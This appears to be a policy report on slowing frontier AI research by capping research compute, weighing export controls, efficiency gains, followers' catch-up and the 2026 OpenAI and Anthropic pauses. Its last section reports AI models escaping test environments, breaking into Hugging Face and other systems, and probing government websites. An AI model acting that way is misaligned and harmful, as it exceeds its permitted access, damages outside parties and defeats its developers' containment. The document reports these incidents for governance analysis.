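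Chinese developers are only beginning to switch away from Nvidia chips for frontier training. Hindustan Times' *China’s AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips* reports that leading developers still relied on Nvidia for their flagship models, but that DeepSeek has been training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei chips.

The chip shortage also seems to have encouraged efficiency. DeepSeek's V3 model needed less computing power to train and run. The company then sold access to its R1 reasoning model for about 4% of what OpenAI charged for o1, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs*. DeepSeek might have pursued low costs without the controls, since cheap models attract customers. Rhodium also expected foreign developers to use the same methods to build larger models, so the savings did not clearly slow anyone's frontier research.

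There is little sign that work moved from training to deployment. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors in May 2025 that the company's advanced chips would go first to advertising and recommendations, which paid immediately, and then to training language models. He said Tencent could make do with weaker chips and better software for other inference. In February 2025, DeepSeek temporarily stopped customers from adding money to their accounts because it was short of servers. In both cases, the shortage partly affected customers.

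ChinaTalk's companion estimate is that China's AI work would need at least 431,000 H100s for inference and 128,000 for training, which makes training's share 23%. This is a single estimate for a whole country and includes recommendations and surveillance, so it can't show whether the controls changed the balance. China's government was also promoting deployment for its own reasons, through AI Plus and model vouchers.

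### Whether the controls work

People who think the controls work argue that the effects take years to appear. A company can keep using chips it bought before a rule took effect, and its gap with competitors widens as they upgrade to better ones. According to Rhodium, American officials in early 2025 expected the effect to become clearer as Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, replaced the H100 generation.

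In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, a former White House official, compares American and Chinese chips by multiplying their quality by their number. On paper, Huawei's best chip in October 2025 was slightly worse than Nvidia's H100, launched in 2022, and McGuire thinks Huawei is probably stuck with an older manufacturing process. ServerNews reports that Epoch AI estimates the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will have less than 4% of the computing power of those Nvidia sells. In *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, Miller credits privileged access to chips with much of the American lead.

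The hardware evidence is strong, but the claim that the controls work with a delay is hard to test, because a supporter can always say the main effect is still to come. Four years after the first rule, Chinese models were only about half a year behind. Either the controls did little for most of that time, or distillation and rented chips hid their effect.

The opposing argument is that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. The economist Haishi Li told Pak that these firms now "have the whole Chinese market". In Acemoglu's theory, the price effect and the market-size effect usually work in opposite directions, but here both reward Chinese chipmakers. Triolo thinks their supply could start to catch up with demand in 2027, after four years of work on replacements for the tools the US cut off.

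Memory may hold China back for longer. The Chinese company CXMT has begun making a type of fast memory that Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of that memory is usable. China wanted to make its own chips long before the 2022 controls, so they can't account for all of its chip industry's growth.

The two arguments are compatible, because the controls could leave China short of compute in 2027 but give it a stronger chip industry by 2032. That outcome might suit someone who wants a few years for safety research, but not someone who wants a permanent American lead.

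### Why the controls say little about a tilt

Most of the controls limit the total amount of advanced compute, so they resemble suppression without a tilt toward deployment. A Chinese company that loses 10,000 rented chips has to decide for itself whether to cut research or service to customers. A domestic policy could set different terms for each use.

The Chinese government also opposes the controls. It subsidises domestic chips and keeps out the H200 to protect the market for them. A government that wanted its own companies to do less frontier research could instead inspect their records, fine them and withhold subsidies, so the effect of the export controls may understate what a government could achieve at home. Chinese developers can also copy the leading American companies, which have nobody ahead of them to copy and so might depend more on their own compute to make progress.

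Export controls came closest to favoring deployment over training while the H20 was legal, but that period was a poor experiment. Chinese companies still had older training chips and could rent newer ones abroad, and they did not publish how they divided their compute between training and deployment. The policy lasted little more than a year before Washington restricted the H20 too. It also coincided with the spread of reinforcement learning, which made the H20 useful for research as well as for serving customers.

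## Proposals to cap the share of compute used for research

Export controls reduce a country's supply of chips but let its companies choose which uses of compute to cut. A cap on the share of compute used for research would instead limit research directly. The most detailed proposals come from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for a 2025 report that predicted dire outcomes from AI. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), in July 2026 the group called for delaying superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people, until 2040. No government has adopted such a cap, so the evidence consists of arguments and models.

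### Minimum shares for customers and safety

In August 2026, AI Futures Project suggested that the US government require each frontier developer to use at least 70% of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research. These percentages are examples, and would leave at most 5% for making models more capable. The group is confident that strict limits would be right once AI can do all of a company's software engineering, which its members expect between 2027 and 2030. They disagree about whether strict limits would be right today, but all favour trying moderate ones.

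The company would have to publish the code and results of its safety research, with limited exceptions. Regulators would otherwise struggle to tell whether a project made models safer or just stronger. A company that used this compute to improve its models would pay the whole cost but have to share the results with its rivals. However, publication could make the safety work less useful, because researchers might avoid testing the company's best methods for fear of revealing them. The group would therefore start with a 5% minimum and raise it only if the work produced mostly safety gains.

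A minimum customer share works differently from a maximum research share when customer demand is low. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and its customers need 50,000. Under a 15% research cap, it could use 15,000 for research and leave the other 35,000 idle or give them to safety work. Under a 70% customer minimum, it would have to cut prices until customers used 70,000 chips, or get rid of nearly 29,000 so that the 50,000 in use by customers made up 70% of the total.

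### Logging, disclosure and audit

The group's November proposal, by Dean and Larsen, starts with measurement. Each company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, the type of chip and the number of chip-hours. For research jobs, the log would also identify the code and data used and any AI agents the job started. The company would convert chip-hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and staff to classify the jobs.

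The company would publish the resulting shares, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimate of the error, and an outside auditor would check them. Dean and Larsen also want each report to describe about 30 projects that the company classed as having little effect on capabilities, chosen at random in proportion to their compute. If a tenth of the compute classed this way actually went to improving capabilities, a sample of 30 would include at least one such project about 96% of the time, though the auditor would still have to recognise it from the description.

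The cap comes after these reports. Dean and Larsen illustrate it with the following shares, which are examples and not measurements of any company.

| Use of compute | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, with the results later used for training | 2% | 1% |
| Screening for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Research that improves capabilities | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
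| Idle | 7% | 7% |

They count the second row as capabilities work, so the capabilities total falls from 66% to 20%. Under the August proposal, companies would instead agree not to train on any customer data.

### The estimate of a one-year delay

Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year. An intelligence explosion is a period in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that capabilities surge. They argue that a policy can slow development only by reducing an input, such as compute or labour, or by making companies use their inputs less efficiently. Once AI systems do most of the research, compute provides much of the labour too. A company with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and fewer AI researchers at once, although each works as fast as before.

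Dean and Larsen call the estimate rough. They published the proposal quickly and are "not very confident in any given detail" of it. They also think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that governments should therefore use the time to set up more lasting rules.

Gan's delay equation gives a somewhat shorter delay, about nine months. A laboratory that would finish in 18 months with 64% of its compute in research would take about 27 months with 15%. This estimate is a rough check and does not appear in Gan or in Dean and Larsen. It assumes that the cap lasts for the whole period, that total compute doubles every six months with or without the cap, and that the pace of research rises with the square root of research compute. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

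| Assumption | Delay |
|---|---|
| As above | 9.1 months |
| Pace depends less on compute (exponent of 0.3) | 6.5 months |
| Pace depends more on compute (exponent of 0.75) | 10.8 months |
| Total compute doubles every 5 months under the cap | 6.7 months |
| Total compute doubles every 12 months under the cap | 18.7 months |
| The true research share is 21% | 6.8 months |

A year is therefore plausible, especially if AI researchers make progress more dependent on compute. A cap that began before AI could do all software engineering would also delay the start of Gan's 18-month period, and the equation doesn't count that delay.

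But a year's delay would not stop research from speeding up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). In Gan's model, cutting the research share from 64% to 15% reduces the pace to 48% of what it would have been. One more doubling would return the company to roughly its pace before the cap.

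Most of the delay would also come too early. AI Futures Project accepts that a constant share adds most of its extra time while models are still relatively weak, when the group thinks time is worth less. Under Gan's equation, about seven of the nine months of delay would come before the laboratory had done half of the research. A cap that tightened as models improved would move more of the delay to later stages.

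The group's alternative is to let companies use only models at least nine months old for AI research. Its modelling suggests that this would allow faster progress than minimum shares at first, but slower progress later. A commenter on AI Futures Project's post pointed out that it could be hard to say when a model's training ended.

### Telling research from other work

The cap depends on a definition of capabilities research that different auditors would apply in the same way. Westover and Sheffield reject the simplest definition, which would count everything an AI company does, because it would leave companies no room to move compute into safety research or serving customers, and because public access spreads knowledge of what models can do. They would ignore activities that use little compute, however useful those are. If their definition proved too hard to apply, they would consider counting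 narrow safety work and product development as capabilities research too.

Counting safety research as capabilities work, along with training, would make the auditor's job easier but weaken the reason for a cap on shares, because a company would gain nothing under the cap by moving chips from training to safety research.

It is unclear how to count compute under existing legal thresholds. Casper, Bailey and Schreier argue in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* that technical ambiguities in the counting create loopholes. They want standards that are hard to game and don't discourage companies from reducing risks. A cap on research's share of compute would need such standards even more, because it would cover thousands of computing jobs instead of the training of one model.

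Companies would have a strong reason to disguise research or move it out of the auditor's view, and Dean and Larsen think their basic procedure is too weak to deal with this. They believe extra checks could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported using 15% for research might really be using 21%, and the delay would fall from about nine months to seven.

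Outside observers could not check compliance with such a cap from a distance. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* notes that a data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering questions about recipes, whereas satellites can count missiles. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) nevertheless lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things that inspectors could verify now or soon. Both can be right if inspectors have access to a company's records. The need for that access makes the scheme easier to apply to American companies than to a foreign rival.

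### Whether customers can use the freed chips

In Dean and Larsen's example, customers' share of compute rises from 19% to 51%. If total compute also quadrupled in a year, as it does in Gan's model, the compute serving customers would grow nearly 11-fold. Anthropic's spending on serving paying customers grew 2.3-fold in the year to the first half of 2026, though a chip shortage limited that growth.

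Customers would probably use most of the extra chips if prices fell far enough. If each 1% cut in price raised use by about 1%, a 63% cut would raise use to 2.7 times its current level and leave revenue unchanged. Anthropic earned $6.84 for each dollar it spent on serving paying customers in the first half of 2026. After such a cut, it would still earn about $2.50 per dollar spent.

The benefits might take longer to reach ordinary businesses. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion article, argues that mainstream companies are adopting AI slowly and can so far use only modest capabilities. It describes Ode, an Anthropic joint venture that places engineers inside other companies to speed up adoption. Heavy users such as programmers could use cheap capacity much sooner, and they may already get more from AI than the businesses a government most wants to reach.

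### Whether customer revenue buys more research compute

A cap on research's share of compute lets research grow with the company. If total compute doubled every six months, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would return to its original amount of research compute in about 13 months. A company at the 15% limit would also have to add nearly six chips for other uses with every extra research chip. If those other chips earned a profit from customers, this requirement would be no burden, and a company that wanted to do more research would have another reason to expand its customer business.

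Extra revenue could therefore shorten the delay. If it allowed the company to double its compute every five months instead of every six, the delay would fall from about nine months to seven. But the cap could deter investors who are paying for the chance of much better models. If compute then doubled only once a year, the delay would be almost 19 months. Companies order much of their capacity well ahead, so these financial effects would take time to appear and would matter less for a one-year emergency measure than for a lasting rule.

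A cap on the amount of research compute would remove this uncertainty, since new customers would not earn a company any more research.

### Firms outside the scheme

AI Futures Project puts the American lead over China at four to eight months. It estimates that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up even if American companies stopped, because they rely on American models and methods. This implies that, with no new American work to follow, Chinese developers would advance at between a third and two-thirds of the present American pace. A cap would slow American companies rather than stop them. If it cut their pace to 48%, Chinese developers would need more than three and a half years to catch up at the top of that range, and would never catch up at the bottom. If Chinese developers instead advanced at the present American pace, they could close a seven-month lead in under 14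 months. The actual time probably lies between these figures, because slower American progress would still give Chinese developers something to copy.

ChinaTalk also concludes that limits on inputs would use up part of the American lead but probably not all of it, partly because each further gain in capability requires multiplying the compute used. A company that gives up much of its compute therefore falls behind less than one might expect. AI Futures Project would let American companies speed up again if China were about to overtake them, which would protect the lead but make the length of the delay depend partly on China.

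A voluntary domestic cap has the same problem, because a company that signs up could fall behind one that doesn't. Dean and Larsen hope that audited reports would let companies trust one another's promises to slow down. A company could use the reports to check that its rivals were keeping such a promise, but rivals could still refuse to make one.

### Taxes, tradable permits and limits on training runs

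In Dean and Larsen's example, the ratio of capabilities research compute to customer compute falls about ninefold. In the worked model of a subsidy or tax, a shift that large would take a tax of about 800% on research compute. A lower rate would be enough if companies could more easily replace research with serving customers, but nobody knows the right rate in advance.

*How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, a blog essay by felipecalerof, argues that this uncertainty favors caps over taxes where a small increase in compute could bring sudden catastrophe. It argues that taxes suit harms that grow gradually, because they let the most valuable research continue and raise money to help society adapt. The essay recommends combining a hard limit on total research compute with a tax that rises as a company approaches that limit.

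The essay also warns of an overhang, a growing gap between what companies are allowed to develop and what better chips and methods would let them develop. In Dean and Larsen's example, lifting a 15% cap and returning to a 64% share would more than quadruple research compute at once. A tax partly reduces this gap because companies can do more research as they become willing to pay more, but for the same reason it slows them less over time.

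Carbon markets combine a cap with a price, and in *AI Cap-and-Trade*, Bornstein and Bedi (2026) propose a similar system for AI. It would limit the power that companies use for consumer inference, the opposite of what Dean and Larsen want. It would exempt training because Bornstein and Bedi think a limit on all AI computing would harm advanced research. They want to cut emissions and help smaller companies.

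Each company would receive free allowances equal to its usual amount of inference multiplied by a benchmark for power use per operation, with adjustments for individual companies. A company that used 10% more power per operation than the benchmark could do only about 91% of its usual inference before it had to buy allowances. More efficient companies could sell their spare allowances.

Bornstein and Bedi prove that companies would do less inference under the scheme than without it. If a is the cost of an operation, b is the price of an allowance to perform one, and k measures how quickly extra computing improves performance, a company chooses this amount:

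x = (k/(a + b))^(1/(k + 1))

When k is 1 and b equals a, inference falls by 29%. The formula does not include the number of free allowances, so the reduction comes entirely from the assumed price. In the worked model, an allowance price equal to 20% of the cost of inference would raise training's share of chips from 43% to 47%.

A government could issue tradable permits for research compute instead. The companies that valued research most would buy them, which would lower the industry's cost of meeting a given limit but could concentrate frontier research in one or two laboratories. felipecalerof objects that compute differs from carbon, which does the same harm wherever a factory emits it, because a unit of compute used in frontier research is more dangerous than one used at a start-up.

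Limits on single training runs are simpler, since laws already count the operations used to train a model. But felipecalerof puts final training runs at only about 10% of research compute. A company that had to halve its largest run could use the freed chips for experiments and do as much research as before. felipecalerof therefore treats a limit on single runs as a backstop to the cap on total research compute.

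Most of these policies would need the same records. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues with medium confidence that nearly any limit on AI research short of switching off the chips requires verified reports of how companies use them. If that is right, the reporting system matters more than the 15% figure, because a government could build it before choosing between a tax and a cap.

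### Legal authority and access

AI Futures Project claimed in an August post that the US government could, with almost no preparation, require companies to slow down. A commenter replied that no existing law gives the government that power. The Supreme Court had ruled 6–3 that the president could not use an emergency-powers law to impose tariffs, which made that law a doubtful basis for a new kind of AI rule. The Defense Production Act exists mainly to make factories produce more, so using it to hold back research would reverse its usual purpose. The commenter estimated that passing a new law and writing detailed rules would take four to six years, by which time AI might already have automated software engineering.

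Another reader answered that Congress has passed emergency laws within days, as it did after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These blog comments have no legal authority, but they point to a gap in the August proposal, which explains what auditors would check in much more detail than how the government would get the power to send them. One reader suggested drafting a bill now to have ready for the next serious incident.

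The Institute for Progress warns against pacing rules that put cautious companies at a disadvantage or create a regulator that others could misuse. In a related argument for share rules, AI Futures Project says a government would find it harder to use one fixed percentage against a company it disliked than to influence an assessor's judgement of that company's risk.

Auditors also need access that a company can't withdraw. A reader of the August post observed that METR had worked inside Anthropic only with the company's permission, which it could withdraw once an audit threatened to hold back training. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish later acknowledged that the company had redacted much of METR's November report, making METR's work harder for others to check. Another reader drew a comparison with banking, where examiners have a legal right to arrive unannounced.

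## Efficiency gains and followers as limits on any restriction

A cap or threshold limits computing power, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling as training methods and data improve. A developer can then match last year's models with a smaller training run. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) compares this to adding chips, because the same hardware can do more. A restricted developer can therefore keep progressing without more computing power, and an unrestricted one needs less hardware to catch up.

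### How long a fixed limit holds

The compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time, a trend that economists and AI researchers call algorithmic efficiency. If a capability needs G times the permitted compute, and the requirement shrinks by a factor of g each year, the capability comes within the limit after log G ÷ log g years. A capability that needs ten times the permitted compute would come within the limit in about 2.1 years if the requirement shrank by a factor of 3 each year, or 1.3 years if it shrank by a factor of 6. To keep its original effect at the faster rate, a limit of 10^25 operations would have to fall to 1.7 × 10^24 after one year and 2.8 × 10^23 after two.

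The best-known estimate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), which relates models' prediction errors to their size, training data and date. It finds that the pretraining compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8.4 months. That is an efficiency gain of 2.7 times a year, which people usually round to three. The data end in 2023 and exclude post-training, which produced many later improvements.

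In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on a single capability scale. They then used families of similar models to estimate how much extra compute raises capability, and attributed the remaining improvement to better software. For example, if ten times the compute adds one point to a model's score, and a model released a year later scores 0.78 points higher with the same compute, then better software has raised the score as much as six times the compute would have. Their main estimate is that software improves by this sixfold amount each year, but it depends heavily on a dozen models from Meta's Llama families.

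A researcher at MIRI, an institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, measured efficiency gains more directly in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*. The researcher tracked the smallest training run that had reached each of several capability levels by each date from 2023 to 2025. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year at the median level and about 60-fold in a weighted average. Estimates for single levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold, because a few unusual models can set the trend. A critic of the method still predicted that the compute needed to match one DeepSeek model would fall about 13-fold in a year, so the practical disagreement was fairly small.

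| Estimate | Gain per year | Range | Time to close a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 | 2.1 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 6 times | 2 to 50 | 1.3 years |
| Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 1 year |
| MIRI, catch-up only | 16 to 60 times | 2 to 200 | 7 to 10 months |

The first range uses updated data and is wider than the original. Epoch AI's 2026 figure is one researcher's best guess for all training, including post-training. Later papers mostly reuse these numbers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also looks at the price of running models, which has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year for a fixed capability. Much of that fall has causes other than better algorithms, such as cheaper hardware. Once adjusted for hardware, the part due to better algorithms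 is close to the pretraining rate, which favours the lower estimates.

The right rate to assume for a policy depends partly on whether anyone has already exceeded the limit. Catch-up is fast because followers can learn from a stronger model, so the higher estimates are more relevant if some developers are exempt or passed the limit before it took effect. The limit should last longer if nobody has trained a model above it, because followers then have no stronger model to copy.

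*The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on clusters too small for governments to monitor. Even without better chips, a single H100 could match a present-day cluster of 758, roughly the size at which the American export rule applies, in about six years if training efficiency triples every year, or in under four if it grows sixfold. These rates may not last that long, since there is a limit to how much of a large model's knowledge a small one can hold.

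### Whether a research cap would slow efficiency gains

A cap on research compute might weaken more slowly than these figures suggest, because finding and using better methods also takes compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the efficiency gain between 2017 and 2023 to two changes whose benefits grow with the size of the training run. One was the move from the LSTM, an older design, to the Transformer, which nearly all current language models use. The other was a better balance between model size and training data.

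In the paper's experiments, a modern Transformer needed 6.3 times less compute than an LSTM at a scale of 10^15 operations, and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Much of the apparent progress may therefore have come from developers using existing designs in larger runs. A developer held at a fixed scale already has the benefit those designs offer at that scale, so it would need new discoveries to become more efficient. If growth in run size accounted for half of the sixfold annual gain, measured in doublings, stopping that growth would cut the gain to about 2.4 times a year, and the tenfold gap would take 2.6 years to close instead of 1.3.

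Research spending supports the same conclusion. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that experiments take most of AI companies' compute. Even MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese followers that could save money by copying, spend far more on experiments than on final training runs. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that look good at small scale but disappoint at large scale. A laboratory without enough chips for large tests could therefore waste its biggest runs on bad ideas.

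The main evidence on the other side concerns improvements in training data. Epoch AI observes that models improved over about a year while training compute grew little, and thinks better data is the more likely explanation. Developers can filter text or write better training tasks without running ever larger experiments. The Transformer result also rests on experiments no larger than 10^18 operations, extrapolated to 10^23, and leaves out improvements in post-training. *GATE* treats efficiency as a single multiplier on compute and acknowledges that this misses differences between scales, so it can't settle the question.

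A cap on all research compute would probably slow efficiency gains, though by an unknown amount. A limit on single training runs would slow them less, because it would not restrict experiments.

### More computation at run time

A developer can also make up for a smaller training run by using more computation when the model answers, letting it reason for longer or make many attempts and keep the best. Suppose a model solves a programming problem in 5% of attempts, while a better-trained model might solve it the first time. In 50 independent attempts, the weaker model has a 92% chance of solving the problem at least once, and automatic tests can pick out the program that works.

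MIRI estimates that using about 25 times the inference compute can make up for cutting training compute to a tenth, the figure used earlier in the price model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites a 2023 estimate by Villalobos and Atkinson that cutting inference compute to a tenth takes 10 to 100 times the training compute. If the same tradeoff held in reverse, cutting training compute to a tenth would take only about 3 to 10 times the inference compute. The tradeoff varies with the task and with how the model uses the extra compute.

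No such rate holds indefinitely. Extra attempts are useless if the model never succeeds, and they help little if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. A program can be tested in seconds, but it may take years to find out whether a business plan works.

Some of the measured gain in training efficiency comes from using more compute to run the model instead. As a check on the catch-up estimate, the MIRI researcher compared two models from Alibaba's Qwen series, released about seven months apart. The newer one used roughly a tenth of the training compute and scored higher, but it cost more to run because it wrote much longer answers. A regulator that looked only at training would count this as a large efficiency gain.

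*Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (Ord, 2025) argues that the effect on governance depends on where developers use the extra inference. If they use it to serve customers, a model trained below a legal threshold can gain capabilities after the developer has counted its training operations. If the limit is 10^25 operations, then at MIRI's rate of exchange between training and inference, a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 by using 25 times as much compute on each answer. After a year in which efficiency triples, it would need only about five times as much.

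That extra cost matters more for everyday use than for rare, valuable tasks. Raising the cost of an answer from one cent to 25 cents could make a mass-market service unprofitable. But one study that the MIRI researcher cites put the cost of using AI to develop a working cyberattack at about $24, and 25 times that is only $600. A rule that limited only training could therefore hold back ordinary deployment while doing little to stop a determined attacker.

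Expensive inference also has advantages for a regulator. Ord expects it to make the first human-level models less disruptive, because few people could afford to run many copies. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, would also matter somewhat less, since users would need many chips to get the best results from them.

Developers can instead use the extra inference inside the laboratory, as in reinforcement learning, to train the model to reach its best answers more directly. This can produce a lasting improvement, and developers can then repeat the process with the improved model.

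### How far followers are behind

Open-weight models give the clearest measure of how quickly followers catch up. They also limit what any later restriction can achieve, because a government can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and late May 2026. Its earlier estimate, for 2023 to October 2025, was three months. Epoch measured the lag for each day by finding the latest date when the leading model was not significantly better than that day's best open model. If the open model's estimated score had to be strictly higher than the leading model's, the lag would rise to six months.

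The true gap may be larger, because developers of open models seem to tune them more heavily to public tests and leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers can't prepare for, and concludes that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two.

The lag also varies by skill. After testing GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) put the lag for cyber tasks at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier measurements. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October estimate of six to seven months for the newer GLM-5.3, so it is unclear whether the gap is still closing. Even a short lag can mean a large difference in ability. CAISI, the American government's AI testing centre, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less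 capable" at cyber tasks than the strongest closed American models.

### How copying shortens the lag

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's outputs, lets a follower skip much of the trial and error that went into developing the stronger model. DeepSeek transferred much of its R1 model's reasoning ability to smaller models by training them on about 800,000 examples, or roughly 4 billion tokens, whereas pretraining can take trillions.

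Copying works less well when the follower's model is much smaller. R1 scored 71.5% on a test of difficult science questions, while a copy with 32 billion weights scored 62.1% and one with 1.5 billion scored 33.8%. Epoch AI guesses that distillation can cut the compute needed for broad capabilities several-fold, but probably not tenfold. Followers still need their own reinforcement learning to build reasoning skills that work across many kinds of task.

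By a rough calculation, if efficiency improves sixfold each year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's training compute would be about 15 months behind without copying. If distillation cut the compute it needed by a factor of three, the lag would fall to eight months. A factor of five would bring it below five months, which is close to the measured lag for open-weight models. The calculation assumes that the follower's other methods are as good as the leader's, which may be generous.

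### Whether followers would keep their pace

If leaders stopped and followers kept their present speed, the followers would catch up in roughly the length of the current lag. But part of that speed comes from copying the leaders' advances. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a cycle in which a leading laboratory moves ahead with an advance, then others work out what it did and close the gap. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Google developed modern Transformer-based language models, the scaling laws that guide large training runs, and reasoning models.

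A follower can gain a lot just from knowing that something is possible. Working from only a general description, a small academic team came fairly close to matching AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, several laboratories produced their own within months. If leaders slowed down, followers would have fewer such examples to pursue and fewer new outputs to copy.

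Followers would keep making progress if the leaders stopped. DeepSeek has developed efficient methods itself, and followers spend heavily on experiments, which means they already do much of the work of turning an idea into a model. The AI Futures Project assumes that Chinese developers would need about a year to catch up with American leaders that had stopped advancing. This evidence makes that assumption plausible, but nobody has observed followers working for a year without leaders advancing ahead of them.

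A shift towards deployment could make it easier for followers to copy the leaders' models. If leaders used their freed chips to offer their strongest models cheaply and widely, followers could collect more outputs from them. Leaders could instead reserve those models for selected customers, which would slow the followers but reduce the deployment that the policy was meant to encourage.

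## The company pauses of 2026

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each paused part of their frontier research for days or weeks, after their models had broken into other organisations' systems or escaped from closed environments. No law required the pauses. They give direct evidence of what a leading developer does with its chips when it stops some of its research, but they were too short to show whether trailing developers could progress as fast without a leader to copy.

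| Work stopped | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release | Break-in at Hugging Face | Two weeks |
| OpenAI: its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | The break-in, and signs that the Astra model had dangerous cyber skills | Until 28 August |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning and internal inference on frontier models | A research model's escape to the internet | 11 days, until 1 October |
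| Anthropic: outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Break-ins by Claude models during tests | Resumed by 31 August |
| Anthropic: higher-risk reinforcement learning | The same break-ins | Several weeks, and longer for some tasks |

### What the companies stopped

In July, several OpenAI models used a software flaw to escape a cybersecurity test and reach the internet, where they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI had removed their usual guardrails because it expected the models to stay inside the test, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks*.

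On 20 July OpenAI shut down the container service that its training runs used, and later restored it with tighter restrictions. It also halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI disclosed this only on 18 August, after the pause had ended, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers continued.

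A separate concern arose on 7 August, when early evidence suggested that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level of cyber capability in the company's safety policy. A model at that level can find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without human help. OpenAI then restricted work on Astra to more secure environments, and many jobs had to wait until engineers moved them there. The largest planned run stayed on hold until 28 August. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) still listed some smaller experimental runs as on hold.

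The September pause was shorter but seems to have covered more of OpenAI's frontier work. A research model had exploited a configuration error during training and reached an outside chatbot, and OpenAI later gave this as the reason for the pause. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) links the pause to different incidents, because OpenAI announced it hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites. OpenAI resumed reinforcement learning and internal inference on its frontier models on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It now trains those models without internet access.

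The Wall Street Journal reported in late September that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests. Holding back a trained model is close to the opposite of shifting investment towards deployment, because the company has already used the research compute and customers don't get the result. OpenAI did release a smaller model in the same family, GPT-6.1 Terra, in late October (Willison 2026).

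Anthropic began looking for similar incidents after OpenAI disclosed its own. On 30 July it reported that Claude models had gained access to real computer systems in three tests because an outside tester had left the internet connection open by mistake. Anthropic stopped outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly stopped internal ones. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that both had resumed by the end of August.

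The more important pause at Anthropic affected training. A reinforcement-learning environment consists of tasks, the software in which a model attempts them, and a way to score the results. Anthropic stopped training unreleased models in the riskier environments for several weeks while it built a classifier that blocks attempts to escape. Most reinforcement learning had resumed by 31 August, but some environments remained paused pending human review or a better classifier. *Anthropic has some alignment problems*, a commentary on both companies' pauses, judges that this pause probably cost much more than the pause in testing.

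Anthropic had also interrupted work before any of these incidents. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of them. In a separate effort that began the same month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Some researchers also moved to security and safeguards. Safety work therefore took staff from both deployment and research, a shift that would not show up under a policy that measured only chips.

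### Where the compute went

OpenAI moved most of the compute it took from Astra-class models to other research, at least in the one week for which it has published figures. In the week after the restrictions of 7 August, compute assigned to Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Compute assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall.

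Those percentages imply that Astra-class models used about a quarter of the compute in these workloads before 7 August and about a tenth afterwards, while the total fell by only about 2%. Researchers who could not use Astra trained and tested other models instead. OpenAI concludes that compute "remains valuable and flexible" and will move to other research uses when new controls arrive.

In July, by contrast, total computing for reinforcement learning fell sharply when OpenAI shut down the service that many training runs needed, because researchers could not avoid the restriction by choosing another model. Between 20 July and 6 August, most computing for Astra-class experiments was used to test the new safety and security measures. The July shutdown may therefore have already lowered the total that remained stable in August.

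A rule that stopped work on a single model, or on models above some level of danger, would therefore have the same weakness as a limit on single training runs, because a developer could move the chips to other research. The August case lasted only a week, though, and researchers might find fewer good substitutes if the restriction lasted for months.

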